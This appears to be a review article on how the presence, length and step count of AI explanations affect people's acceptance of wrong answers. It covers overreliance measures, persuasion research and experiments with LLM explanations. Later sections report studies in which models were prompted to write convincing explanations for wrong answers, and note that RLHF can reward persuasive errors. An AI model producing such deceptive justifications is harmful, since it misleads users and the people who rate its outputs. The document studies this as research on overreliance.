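# How the Length and Number of Steps in AI Explanations Affect Human Acceptance of Wrong Answers

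## What it means to accept a wrong answer, and how studies measure it

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons for their answers, in anywhere from one sentence to several pages. People who know the subject can check those reasons against their own knowledge, but others have to judge the answer by the text that comes with it. Psychologists and computer scientists run experiments to test how well people do this, and whether explanations make them more likely to accept wrong answers.

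In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked participants whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw a response from "Theta", an invented LLM, and then gave their own answer. In one version, Theta wrongly answered yes, and its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. The researchers had asked participants not to search the web, so those who saw no source links had only the explanation to go on. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about half, which shows that Theta's answer is wrong. A reader who notices two large, specific numbers but doesn't compare them may well answer yes too, and so accept a wrong answer.

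Acceptance of wrong answers is the share of incorrect AI answers that people judge correct or adopt as their own. Acceptance of correct answers is the corresponding share of correct AI answers. Following wrong AI advice is also called overreliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior. Trust is an attitude and does not always match behavior. For example, a person in a hurry may act on an answer they do not much trust.

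### What the user sees

An explanation, or rationale, is any text that accompanies an answer and gives reasons for it, whether or not those reasons produced the answer. Researchers in explainable AI often use "explanation" more narrowly, to mean an account of how a system reached its output, but Kim and colleagues and most experiments with LLMs use the everyday sense.

A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer and defends it, while a chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Some models write a chain of thought when a prompt asks for it, and developers train others, called reasoning models, to do it by default. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* describes them as using "internal reasoning tokens" before they respond (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). A reasoning trace is the full chain of thought of such a model,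 as shown to a user, and a reasoning summary is a shortened version of it.

These texts can look very different even when the answer is the same. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) includes all of them for one integral that the AI solved correctly. The trace derives the same symmetry rule twice, repeatedly checks whether the rule applies, and ends by discussing how to format the answer. The summary is two short paragraphs. It replaces the longest stretch of calculation with "After performing the necessary calculations", so a reader could not check that part for mistakes. The post-hoc explanation is a tidy textbook derivation written by a different model, which was instructed to explain why the answer was correct. In the experiment, that model received the same instructions for wrong answers.

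Products differ in which of these they show users. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes traces as typically available to users. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what appears to be a summary. They took their traces from DeepSeek R1 because that model makes them accessible.

A trace can also be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. Researchers can test this by altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Even a faithful trace may contain a mistake, since the model may have relied on a bad step. Acceptance measures whether readers find the text convincing, which is separate from whether the trace is faithful or correct.

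### Presence, length and step count

An explanation's presence, length and step count are easy to confuse. Presence is whether the user sees an explanation, length is the number of words in it, and step count is the number of separate inferences or calculations in it.

Theta's correct response to the Brazil question shows that an explanation's length and step count can differ widely. The explanation has four sentences, but its argument consists of only one division and one comparison. One sentence mentions that Brazil is the continent's largest country by area, and the last repeats the conclusion. A writer could double the number of words without adding a step.

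Kim and colleagues varied whether participants saw an explanation with the answer, and a 180-word limit kept the explanations from differing much in length. Their experiment therefore cannot show the effect of lengthening an explanation from 50 words to 500. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did vary length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For GPT-3.5, one of their models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Another version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Comparing that version with the short explanations is closer to testing the presence of an explanation than its length.

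Neither experiment controlled the number of steps. Longer explanations tend to contain more steps as well as more words, so a difference between the effects of long and short explanations could come from either. To separate the two, a study would need to compare explanations with the same word count but different numbers of steps, or explanations that present the same steps in more or fewer words.

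### Judging the answer, or answering first

The most direct way to measure acceptance is to have people judge whether the AI's answer is correct. Palod and colleagues recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had enough background to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgement.

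In a similar design, used for the Brazil question, people see the AI's response and then give their own answer. Agreement is the share of cases in which the two match. Some people would have given the same answer without the AI, so the agreement rate alone overstates its influence. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, so many participants probably leaned toward the wrong answer before they read Theta's response. Comparing answers given with and without an explanation is still valid if the study assigns explanations at random, because the same leanings are then present in both conditions.

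Other researchers make people answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. This is the judge-advisor design, which psychologists had used to study how people take advice from each other. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this design. It allows two more measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Weight of advice, which suits numerical estimates, is how far a person moves toward the AI's answer, divided by the distance between that answer and their first one. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's 70 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

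When people answer once before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can define overreliance strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines it as changing a correct first answer after getting wrong advice. If the first answer already matches the advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI. But someone who keeps a wrong first answer after the AI gives the same one has still accepted a wrong answer. Raees and Papangelis describe an older scoring method that counts this case as overreliance and a newer one that leaves it out, so the same responses can yield two different overreliance rates.

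Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer also changes their behaviour. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets and found that people mostly stuck to their first answer. They switched 34% of the time when the AI contradicted them and was right, and kept their answer 80% of the time when it contradicted them and was wrong. Chatbot users usually see the AI's answer before committing to their own, so they may well accept more of its answers. For someone who cannot solve the problem, a first answer is little more than a guess, so the judge-the-answer design is closer to their situation.

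All these designs treat an answer as either right or wrong and acceptance as a single yes or no. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that real LLM outputs are often partly right, and that influence builds up over a conversation. The simplification is tolerable for exam problems and factual questions, but much less so for advice or writing.

### A hundred answers

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 50 are correct. Without explanations, people accept 30 of the correct answers and 25 of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 40 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. The last column of the table adds a different hypothetical explanation that helps people tell correct answers from wrong ones.

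| | No explanation | Explanation that raises acceptance | Explanation that improves discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 50) | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 50) | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Agreement with the AI | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| Accuracy of people's judgements | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 45% | 47% | 27% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.37 |
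| Response bias (c) | −0.13 | −0.68 | −0.16 |

Accuracy is the share of judgements in which a person accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. It is 55% in both columns, from 30 plus 25 in the first and 40 plus 15 in the second. But people accepted ten more wrong answers in the second column, which raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50% to 70%. A researcher who reported only accuracy would miss this increase and conclude that the explanations had no effect.

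Agreement rises from 55% to 75% in the second column, but we can't tell from agreement alone whether people judged the answers better. In the last column agreement is 55%, the same as without explanations, although people judge the answers far better. Trust ratings have a similar weakness. A seven-point rating of "I trust the AI system's outputs" would probably rise with agreement in the second column, but it would not record which answers the person had wrongly trusted.

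Palod and colleagues report a measure they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The name makes it easy to confuse with acceptance of wrong answers, which is the share of wrong answers that people accept. In the example, false trust rises only from 45% to 47% because people also accept more correct answers.

People's accuracy also depends on how often the AI is right. If 90 of the 100 answers were correct and people accepted the same proportions of correct and wrong answers as before, explanations would raise accuracy from 59% to 75%, even though people would accept 70% of the wrong answers instead of 50%. With a nearly perfect AI, people who accept every answer appear to have good judgment. This is one reason experimenters often fix the AI's accuracy near 50%, well below what current models achieve on many tasks.

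What separates the second column from the third is the difference between a shift in acceptance and a change in discrimination. Discrimination is how well a person tells correct AI answers from incorrect ones, whatever their overall readiness to accept. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, puts a number on each. Call the acceptance rate for correct answers the hit rate, H, and the acceptance rate for wrong answers the false-alarm rate, F. With z as the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve,

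$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A d′ of zero means people accept wrong answers as readily as correct ones. A negative c means they lean toward accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean toward rejecting them. In the second column of the table, c falls steeply, while d′ rises only from 0.25 to 0.32 and remains low. In the third column, c hardly changes and d′ rises to more than five times its starting value. Berger and colleagues apply the same two measures to advice-taking, but they compute the rates only over cases where the AI contradicted the person's first answer.

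Berger and colleagues show that people who are less accurate than an AI make better decisions on average when they accept more of its advice, even if they get no better at spotting its errors. But these people also accept more wrong answers, and how much that matters depends on how much harm a single error does.

Some experiments ask for confidence instead of a yes or no. In Steyvers and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Discrimination then becomes the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, a measure known as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. The usual measure of it, expected calibration error, sorts the N estimates into M bins by confidence and averages the gap in each bin between mean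 confidence and actual accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where |Bₘ| is the number of estimates in bin m. If people are 90% sure of a batch of answers and only 55% of them are correct, that bin contributes a gap of 35 points. Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. A person who says "50%" to each of the 100 answers above is perfectly calibrated and has not told a single correct answer from a wrong one.

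### Why acceptance matters in training

Human judgements of AI answers also serve as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people two outputs for the same request and ask which is better. They use many of these choices, called preference labels, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would choose. They then train the chatbot to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This process rewards correctness only as far as labellers can recognise it. When a labeller prefers a wrong answer with a persuasive explanation to a correct answer with a thin one, the label rewards the error and perhaps the style of explanation too. Kim and colleagues suspect that LLMs explain themselves by default because people prefer verbose responses, and Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that raters often favour confident-sounding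 responses whether or not they are correct. Acceptance may not translate directly into preference, however, because a labeller compares two outputs instead of accepting or rejecting one. If both have equally long and fluent explanations, a general readiness to accept explained answers favours neither. It favours the wrong answer when that answer has the explanation people find more convincing.

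## Psychological findings on message length, detail and steps

Decades before LLMs existed, psychologists tested whether people are persuaded by an argument's form, such as its length or number of reasons, as well as its content. Most participants were deciding whether to do a favour or change an opinion, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether people accept wrong answers. Researchers still use them to predict how people will respond to AI explanations, although several of the famous findings have weak evidence behind them.

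### Reasons without content

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had experimenters ask 120 people at a university copying machine in New York to let them use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard "because I have to make copies", which adds no information, and a third group heard "because I'm in a rush". When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 60% agreed when given no reason, 93% when given the empty reason and 94% when given the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a familiar script of agreeing to a small favour when given any reason.

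The effect disappeared when the experimenter had more pages to copy than the other person. 24% agreed when given no reason, 24% when given the empty reason, and 42% when given the real one. Langer and colleagues took this to mean that people start to think about a reason once saying yes would inconvenience them.

The groups were very small, however. For small favours, agreement rose from nine people out of 15 (60%) to 14 out of 15 (93%). In *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) combined the results for small and large favours and found that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. The difference in this effect between small and large favours is also uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

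Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, repeated the copying machine experiment with new wordings and did not reproduce the result in either of the two studies that included the original requests. In another of her studies, people were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". If the word "because" were enough, both reasons should have worked equally well. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the popular version, in which any reason works as well as a real one.

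*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in software. Thirty people used a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad. One group saw no explanations. Another saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third read how the algorithm used calories and nutritional values, and how certain it was. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four out of ten people did in each of the other groups. Trust ratings were also higher with both kinds of explanation.

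With ten people per group, a gap as wide as zero versus four would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the explanations made no difference. One of the supposedly empty explanations also contained a promise that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation". All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so the promise may have persuaded them more than the form of the sentence did. Choosing the salad also wasn't clearly a mistake, since the mother had said she would eat it if avoiding it affected the result too much.

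Spillner, Ringe and colleagues got a result in the opposite direction in *My, my, how can I resist you?*. Their participants judged whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers with help from an AI. Fewer people followed the AI when they saw "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI made its prediction. Unlike "Necessary for the algorithm", a bogus explanation makes claims about the song that a listener can disagree with.

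### Counting arguments

A longer explanation often contains more reasons, and a reader might count them instead of weighing them. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested this in 1984 with a proposal to make students pass a comprehensive exam. Students read either three or nine arguments, which were all strong or all specious. *"Top 10" Reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) gives as examples a strong argument that a national board would give the university its highest rating, and a specious one that examining only graduate students was like racial discrimination.

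Petty and Cacioppo told some students that new exams might start the next year and others that the exams were ten years off. Students who might soon face the exams found three strong arguments more persuasive than nine specious ones, while the other students found the nine specious arguments more persuasive. Petty and Cacioppo concluded that readers with nothing at stake treat a larger number of arguments as a sign that the conclusion is right.

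An earlier experiment had suggested the opposite. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had students read an interview in which a university administrator gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as switching to a trimester system. Students who expected to discuss the topic later moved about 3.0 points toward the administrator's view on a 15-point scale after six arguments, and 1.3 points after two. Students who expected to discuss something else moved 2.3 and 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Chaiken proposed that involved readers think about the arguments, so six give them more to agree with, while uninvolved readers go by whether they like the speaker.

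In Chaiken's data, six arguments persuaded people more than two did, but the effect of the extra arguments did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.24). The extra arguments also gave people more reasons, and it's sensible to be more convinced by six good reasons than by two.

Few researchers have tried to repeat Petty and Cacioppo's result. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment in which students read three or nine arguments of moderate quality. To make some of the students care about the issue, the experimenters had them vote on their own final exam questions. Neither the number of arguments nor involvement had a significant effect, perhaps because the mention of an exam made everyone read carefully. Radboud University's *The quality and quantity of arguments*, a project that began in June 2026, will repeat the classic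 study four times because it "has hardly been replicated". Marketing researchers still build on Petty and Cacioppo's result. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness*, cites "the more arguments, the better" as a heuristic that earlier work supports.

A related idea is that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the strength of an argument than other people do. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that finding, with 2,365 participants. The participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but the study found no reliable sign that this difference depended on how much they enjoyed thinking. The evidence that careful readers judge arguments by their strength, while careless readers judge them by their number,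 is therefore weaker than textbook accounts suggest.

### The same arguments in more words

The studies by Petty and Cacioppo and by Chaiken changed the number of reasons along with the number of words. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to testing length alone. They gave 120 psychology students an interview in which a biology student made three arguments against environmental preservation. The arguments averaged about 160 words in the long version and between 71 and 83 in the short one, but both versions contained essentially the same information. Readers in a pretest rated the two versions as similarly strong and easy to understand.

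Some weeks earlier, the students had listed the facts they knew about preservation and the times they had acted on the issue. Among the 39 who listed the least, the long version moved opinions about 1.5 points further than the short one on a 15-point scale. Among those who listed the most, the difference was at most 0.2 points.

The students with little knowledge are the closest match in this older research to a chatbot user who cannot check an answer. They rated the weak arguments as much less valid than the strong ones, yet the long, weak message changed their opinions the most. If AI users behave the same way, they may recognise that an explanation is poor and accept its conclusion anyway, and a researcher who only asked them to rate explanations would miss this. The evidence is tentative because Wood and colleagues had around ten students in each cell of the design, and the overall test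 of whether knowledge changed the effect of length was not significant.

They also suggest that people might associate length with strength because, in everyday experience, strong cases often come with more detail. This association is reasonable when a longer case takes more knowledge to write. It is less useful with an LLM, which can write a long, fluent defence of a wrong answer as easily as of a right one.

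In a 2015 study of 322 people, Deena Weisberg and colleagues found that participants rated longer explanations of psychological findings as more satisfying. Explanations with irrelevant neuroscience also got higher ratings, regardless of length. In a second study, 255 people chose between good and bad explanations. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. However, someone can find an explanation satisfying without believing the answer it supports.

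### Detail that makes a story seem likelier

In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an error that they called the conjunction fallacy. They told 142 students about Linda, who is 31, outspoken and bright, and who was deeply concerned with discrimination as a philosophy student. They then asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option got 85% of the votes. It cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims A and B,

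$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

The extra detail fits the description of Linda, and people seem to judge how well a story fits instead of how likely it is.

Detail can also make an event seem more likely by supplying a cause. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The typical estimate was 0.14%. A separate group gave a typical estimate of 0.47% for a Russian invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine, even though it was one more thing that had to happen.

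Other researchers have reproduced the Linda result many times, but the share of people who make the error depends on the wording. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet on one of the statements, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. In a similar problem about a health survey, 65% made the error when the question asked for percentages and 25% when it asked for the number of people out of 100. Critics argue that some people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their choice is not a mistake.

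### Chains of steps

A chain of reasoning is a conjunction too, since the chain is sound only if every step is right. If an explanation has n steps and each has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that all of them are right is pⁿ. For ten steps at 95% each,

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

With 20 steps it falls to 36%. A reader who finds each step plausible may not notice how quickly the small doubts add up.

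Maya Bar-Hillel found a mistake of this kind in 1973, when she offered people a choice between two bets. The first was on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red, putting the marble back each time. The second was on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. Most people preferred the first bet, although it succeeds only 48% of the time, against 50% for the second. People's estimates of the chance that a series of events will all happen seem to stay too close to the chance of a single event.

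The 60% figure is the chance that every step is right, which is different from the chance that the answer is right. A model may make a slip that does not affect the result, correct it later without saying so, or reach the right option by luck. If r is the chance that the answer is right despite at least one faulty step, then

$$P(\text{answer right}) = p^n + (1 - p^n)\,r$$

In the ten-step example, the answer is right 60% of the time if r is zero and 80% of the time if r is one half.

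Steps are rarely independent either. A model that misreads the question may get several steps wrong at once, while in other cases each error occurs alone. If we don't assume independence, the chance that ten 95% steps are all right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Cutting steps from an explanation does not make the reasoning more reliable. A writer who replaces ten small steps with two large ones, each 75% likely to be right, will get both right only 56% of the time if the two are independent.

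The comparison with Linda is also limited because the feminist detail only adds a claim, while an explanation adds claims and gives evidence for the answer. A reader who becomes more confident in a result after reading a good derivation has made no error. The fallacy would be to think the answer and all its steps are more likely to be right than the answer alone.

### How more text could persuade less

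Longer explanations can also make people more sceptical, because each added sentence gives readers who are willing to check another chance to notice a fault. In the Brazil question, Theta's two population figures gave readers a way to catch its mistake, which a bare "yes" would not have done.

Adding weak reasons to a strong case can make it less persuasive, even when they are all true. Weaver and colleagues compared real "top 10" lists from public campaigns with shorter versions that kept only the strongest reasons. Smokers who read two reasons to quit rated how inclined they were to do so at 5.4 out of 7, against 3.9 for those who read ten. The longer list included the same two reasons plus weaker ones, such as better-smelling clothes. Students were also keener to vote after reading three reasons than after reading ten. Yet when 34 other people were asked to choose an anti-smoking campaign,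 88% picked the longer list.

They argue that people who write a message add up the strength of its reasons, while people who read it take something like an average. The two strongest reasons to quit got a mean rating of 6.6 out of 7 for seriousness, and the other eight got 5.8, so averaging all ten would lower the rating from 6.6 to about 6.0. But smokers' ratings of the severity of the consequences fell much further, from 6.4 to 4.8. Either something besides averaging contributed to the drop, or chance exaggerated the effect in an experiment with only 34 smokers.

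In a third study, about exercise, the shorter list worked better only for students who enjoyed thinking. The ten reasons worked slightly better for the others, but not significantly. That fits the idea that dilution happens only when people read closely. These results still conflict with those of Weisberg and colleagues, whose participants found explanations more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. Padding may hurt when readers can see that it is weak and help when it looks like expertise, which would make it most effective on readers who know little about the subject.

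### Rival predictions for AI explanations

Langer and colleagues proposed that people respond mainly to whether an answer comes with a reason. If so, acceptance should rise when an explanation is added but stay the same however long the explanation is. Acceptance could also stay the same across lengths if longer explanations made some readers more accepting and helped others find mistakes, so that the two effects cancelled out.

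Acceptance of wrong answers is more likely to rise steadily with length or the number of steps if people who cannot judge the content take these as signs of quality. Acceptance of correct answers should then rise too, and people should get no better at telling the two apart. If longer explanations mainly helped people find faults, acceptance of wrong answers should fall while acceptance of correct answers held steady or rose.

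Together, the two processes can make acceptance peak or dip at middle lengths. In the invented example below, people who notice a fault always reject the answer, and those who notice none accept it more readily as the explanation grows. The two cases differ only in whether people keep checking when the text gets long.

| Length of explanation | Acceptance if no fault noticed | Fault noticed, careful reading throughout | Wrong answers accepted | Fault noticed, long text skimmed | Wrong answers accepted |
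|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 50% | 10% | 45% | 10% | 45% |
| 200 words | 70% | 20% | 56% | 45% | 39% |
| 800 words | 75% | 40% | 45% | 10% | 68% |

When people read carefully at every length, they accept wrong answers most often at 200 words, because the explanation is long enough to impress them but not long enough for them to find many of its faults. When they skim the long text, they accept wrong answers least often at 200 words, the only length at which they check well. A researcher who compared only 50 words with 800 would report no effect in the first case and only an increase in the second.

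## Experiments comparing answers with and without an explanation

The simplest way to test whether explanations make people accept wrong answers is to show some people an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation. Most of the evidence that explanations cause overreliance comes from such experiments. In many of them, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, right or wrong. A few found no effect or the opposite effect, and their results suggest what explanations need to help people catch mistakes.

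### Matching the AI's accuracy to people's

By 2020, several teams had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one of them, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time. People who had the AI's help reached 75%, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Explanations could therefore have raised accuracy just by making people accept the AI's answers more often.

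Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, with an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with an AI that was right 65% of the time. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. The other groups also saw an explanation.

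For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases, so they added no text. The LSAT explanations were closer to what a chatbot writes. Each was an argument of at most two sentences for the recommended answer. The researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a test preparation book and wrote equally concise arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with the simplest kind, which defended only the recommended answer. This kind helped when the AI was right, but for the beer reviews and LSAT questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. Few LSAT participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI, since only 2% mentioned doing so when asked how they had used its help.

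On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised participants' accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have stopped trusting the AI after seeing it make obvious errors. One participant wrote that they ignored the AI's advice after it led them to two wrong answers.

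About 100 people took part in each condition, but they all saw the same few mistakes. The AI was wrong about eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. One or two unusual items could have changed the result for a whole task, so these data alone are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Explanations written by language models

ChatGPT wrote the explanations used in the experiment with Theta, the invented LLM. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight questions each. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither, and each participant saw every combination once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's, along with the discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) calculated from those rates.

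| Theta's response | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

In the first two rows, d′ is negative because people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This happened because most people would have got the chosen questions wrong anyway. The changes between rows are more informative than the negative values. Adding an explanation mainly changed c, meaning people became more willing to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Adding sources mainly changed d′, meaning people got better at telling Theta's correct answers from its wrong ones.

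Explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than five percentage points when there were no sources, a difference that could be due to chance. With sources, they raised it from 68% to 77%. Averaged over both conditions, acceptance rose from 73% to 80%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Adding an explanation raised the average rating to 5.5 out of 7 for both wrong answers (from 2.8) and correct ones (from 2.6). When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation.

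Some of the difference may come from suspicion of the unexplained answers. Every participant saw Theta explain some answers and not others, and 28 of them wrote that they had rejected an answer because it lacked an explanation. People who saw only one-line answers might not find them odd and might accept more of them. If so, the explanations themselves persuaded people less than the difference suggests.

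Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, avoided this problem by showing each person only one kind of response. Their 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, or whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about the student or earner and a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants saw nothing else. The rest also read an explanation by GPT-4o, written in a neutral style, a persuasive style or what the prompt called "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". One explanation in the third style described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

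The three kinds of explanation had similar average word counts. People followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but the increase over showing the prediction alone was significant only for the neutral explanation (p = 0.03). Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow the most persuasive explanations most often, but the effect seemed to taper off, perhaps because the propaganda was too obvious to be convincing.

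Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in following the AI came from cases where its prediction was wrong. This finding fits the results of Bansal and colleagues, but the lack of a significant effect on accuracy adds little support by itself. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and explanations make people follow it five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy would rise by 3.5 points from following correct predictions and fall by 1.5 points from following wrong ones. An experiment of this size could easily miss the net gain of two points.

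A wrong prediction in this task also differs from a wrong answer to a factual question. A student who attends every class and has never failed a course may still fail this one, and someone who accepted the prediction that the student would pass made a reasonable guess that happened to be wrong. The explanation was only an interpretation of facts already in the table, so reading it more carefully could not have revealed the outcome.

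In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who evaluate innovations. In their field experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often, but their choices were no better than those of people who saw only the recommendation. The AI's help improved screening overall. There was no answer key, so the researchers measured the quality of the choices against in-depth evaluations by experts.

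### Convincing explanations for false claims

Fact-checking is a harder test for explanations because people who write false claims may want them to look true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) used claims that crowdworkers had written to fool other people. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ChatGPT's verdict with a one-paragraph explanation, and some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia.

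ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. With its help, participants' accuracy rose from 59% to 74%. Accuracy was about the same with the Wikipedia passages, but participants took two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong, people agreed with it 65% of the time. Participants who saw only the claim reached the same wrong verdict 51% of the time, and those with the passages 46% of the time. People spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed anything wrong. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

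The comparison group saw no AI verdict at all, so a "false" from ChatGPT without an explanation might have produced much of the gap between 51% and 65% that researchers often cite as an effect of explanations. Each group also had only 16 people, and the difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of an explanation separately from that of the verdict. Their 1,192 participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, either alone or with a brief explanation, and could change their rating. The researchers generated the explanations by asking GPT-3, an early LLM, to complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because...". In half of the explanations,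 they asked GPT-3 to defend the wrong side.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases, the verdict accounted for about 70% of the total change. If the same were true in the experiment by Si and colleagues, most of the harm there would have come from ChatGPT's wrong verdicts rather than from its explanations.

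Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be mostly because of what people already believed, rather than the quality of the writing. Someone who already correctly believes that a headline is false has less room to change their rating after an honest explanation, while a deceptive one can change it a lot.

People were less easily convinced when the reasons did not support the verdict. Danry and colleagues classed an explanation as logically invalid if its claims could all be true without showing whether the headline was true. People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower after invalid explanations than after valid ones. Scoring higher on a test of careful thinking did not protect people, and those who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after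 a deceptive explanation.

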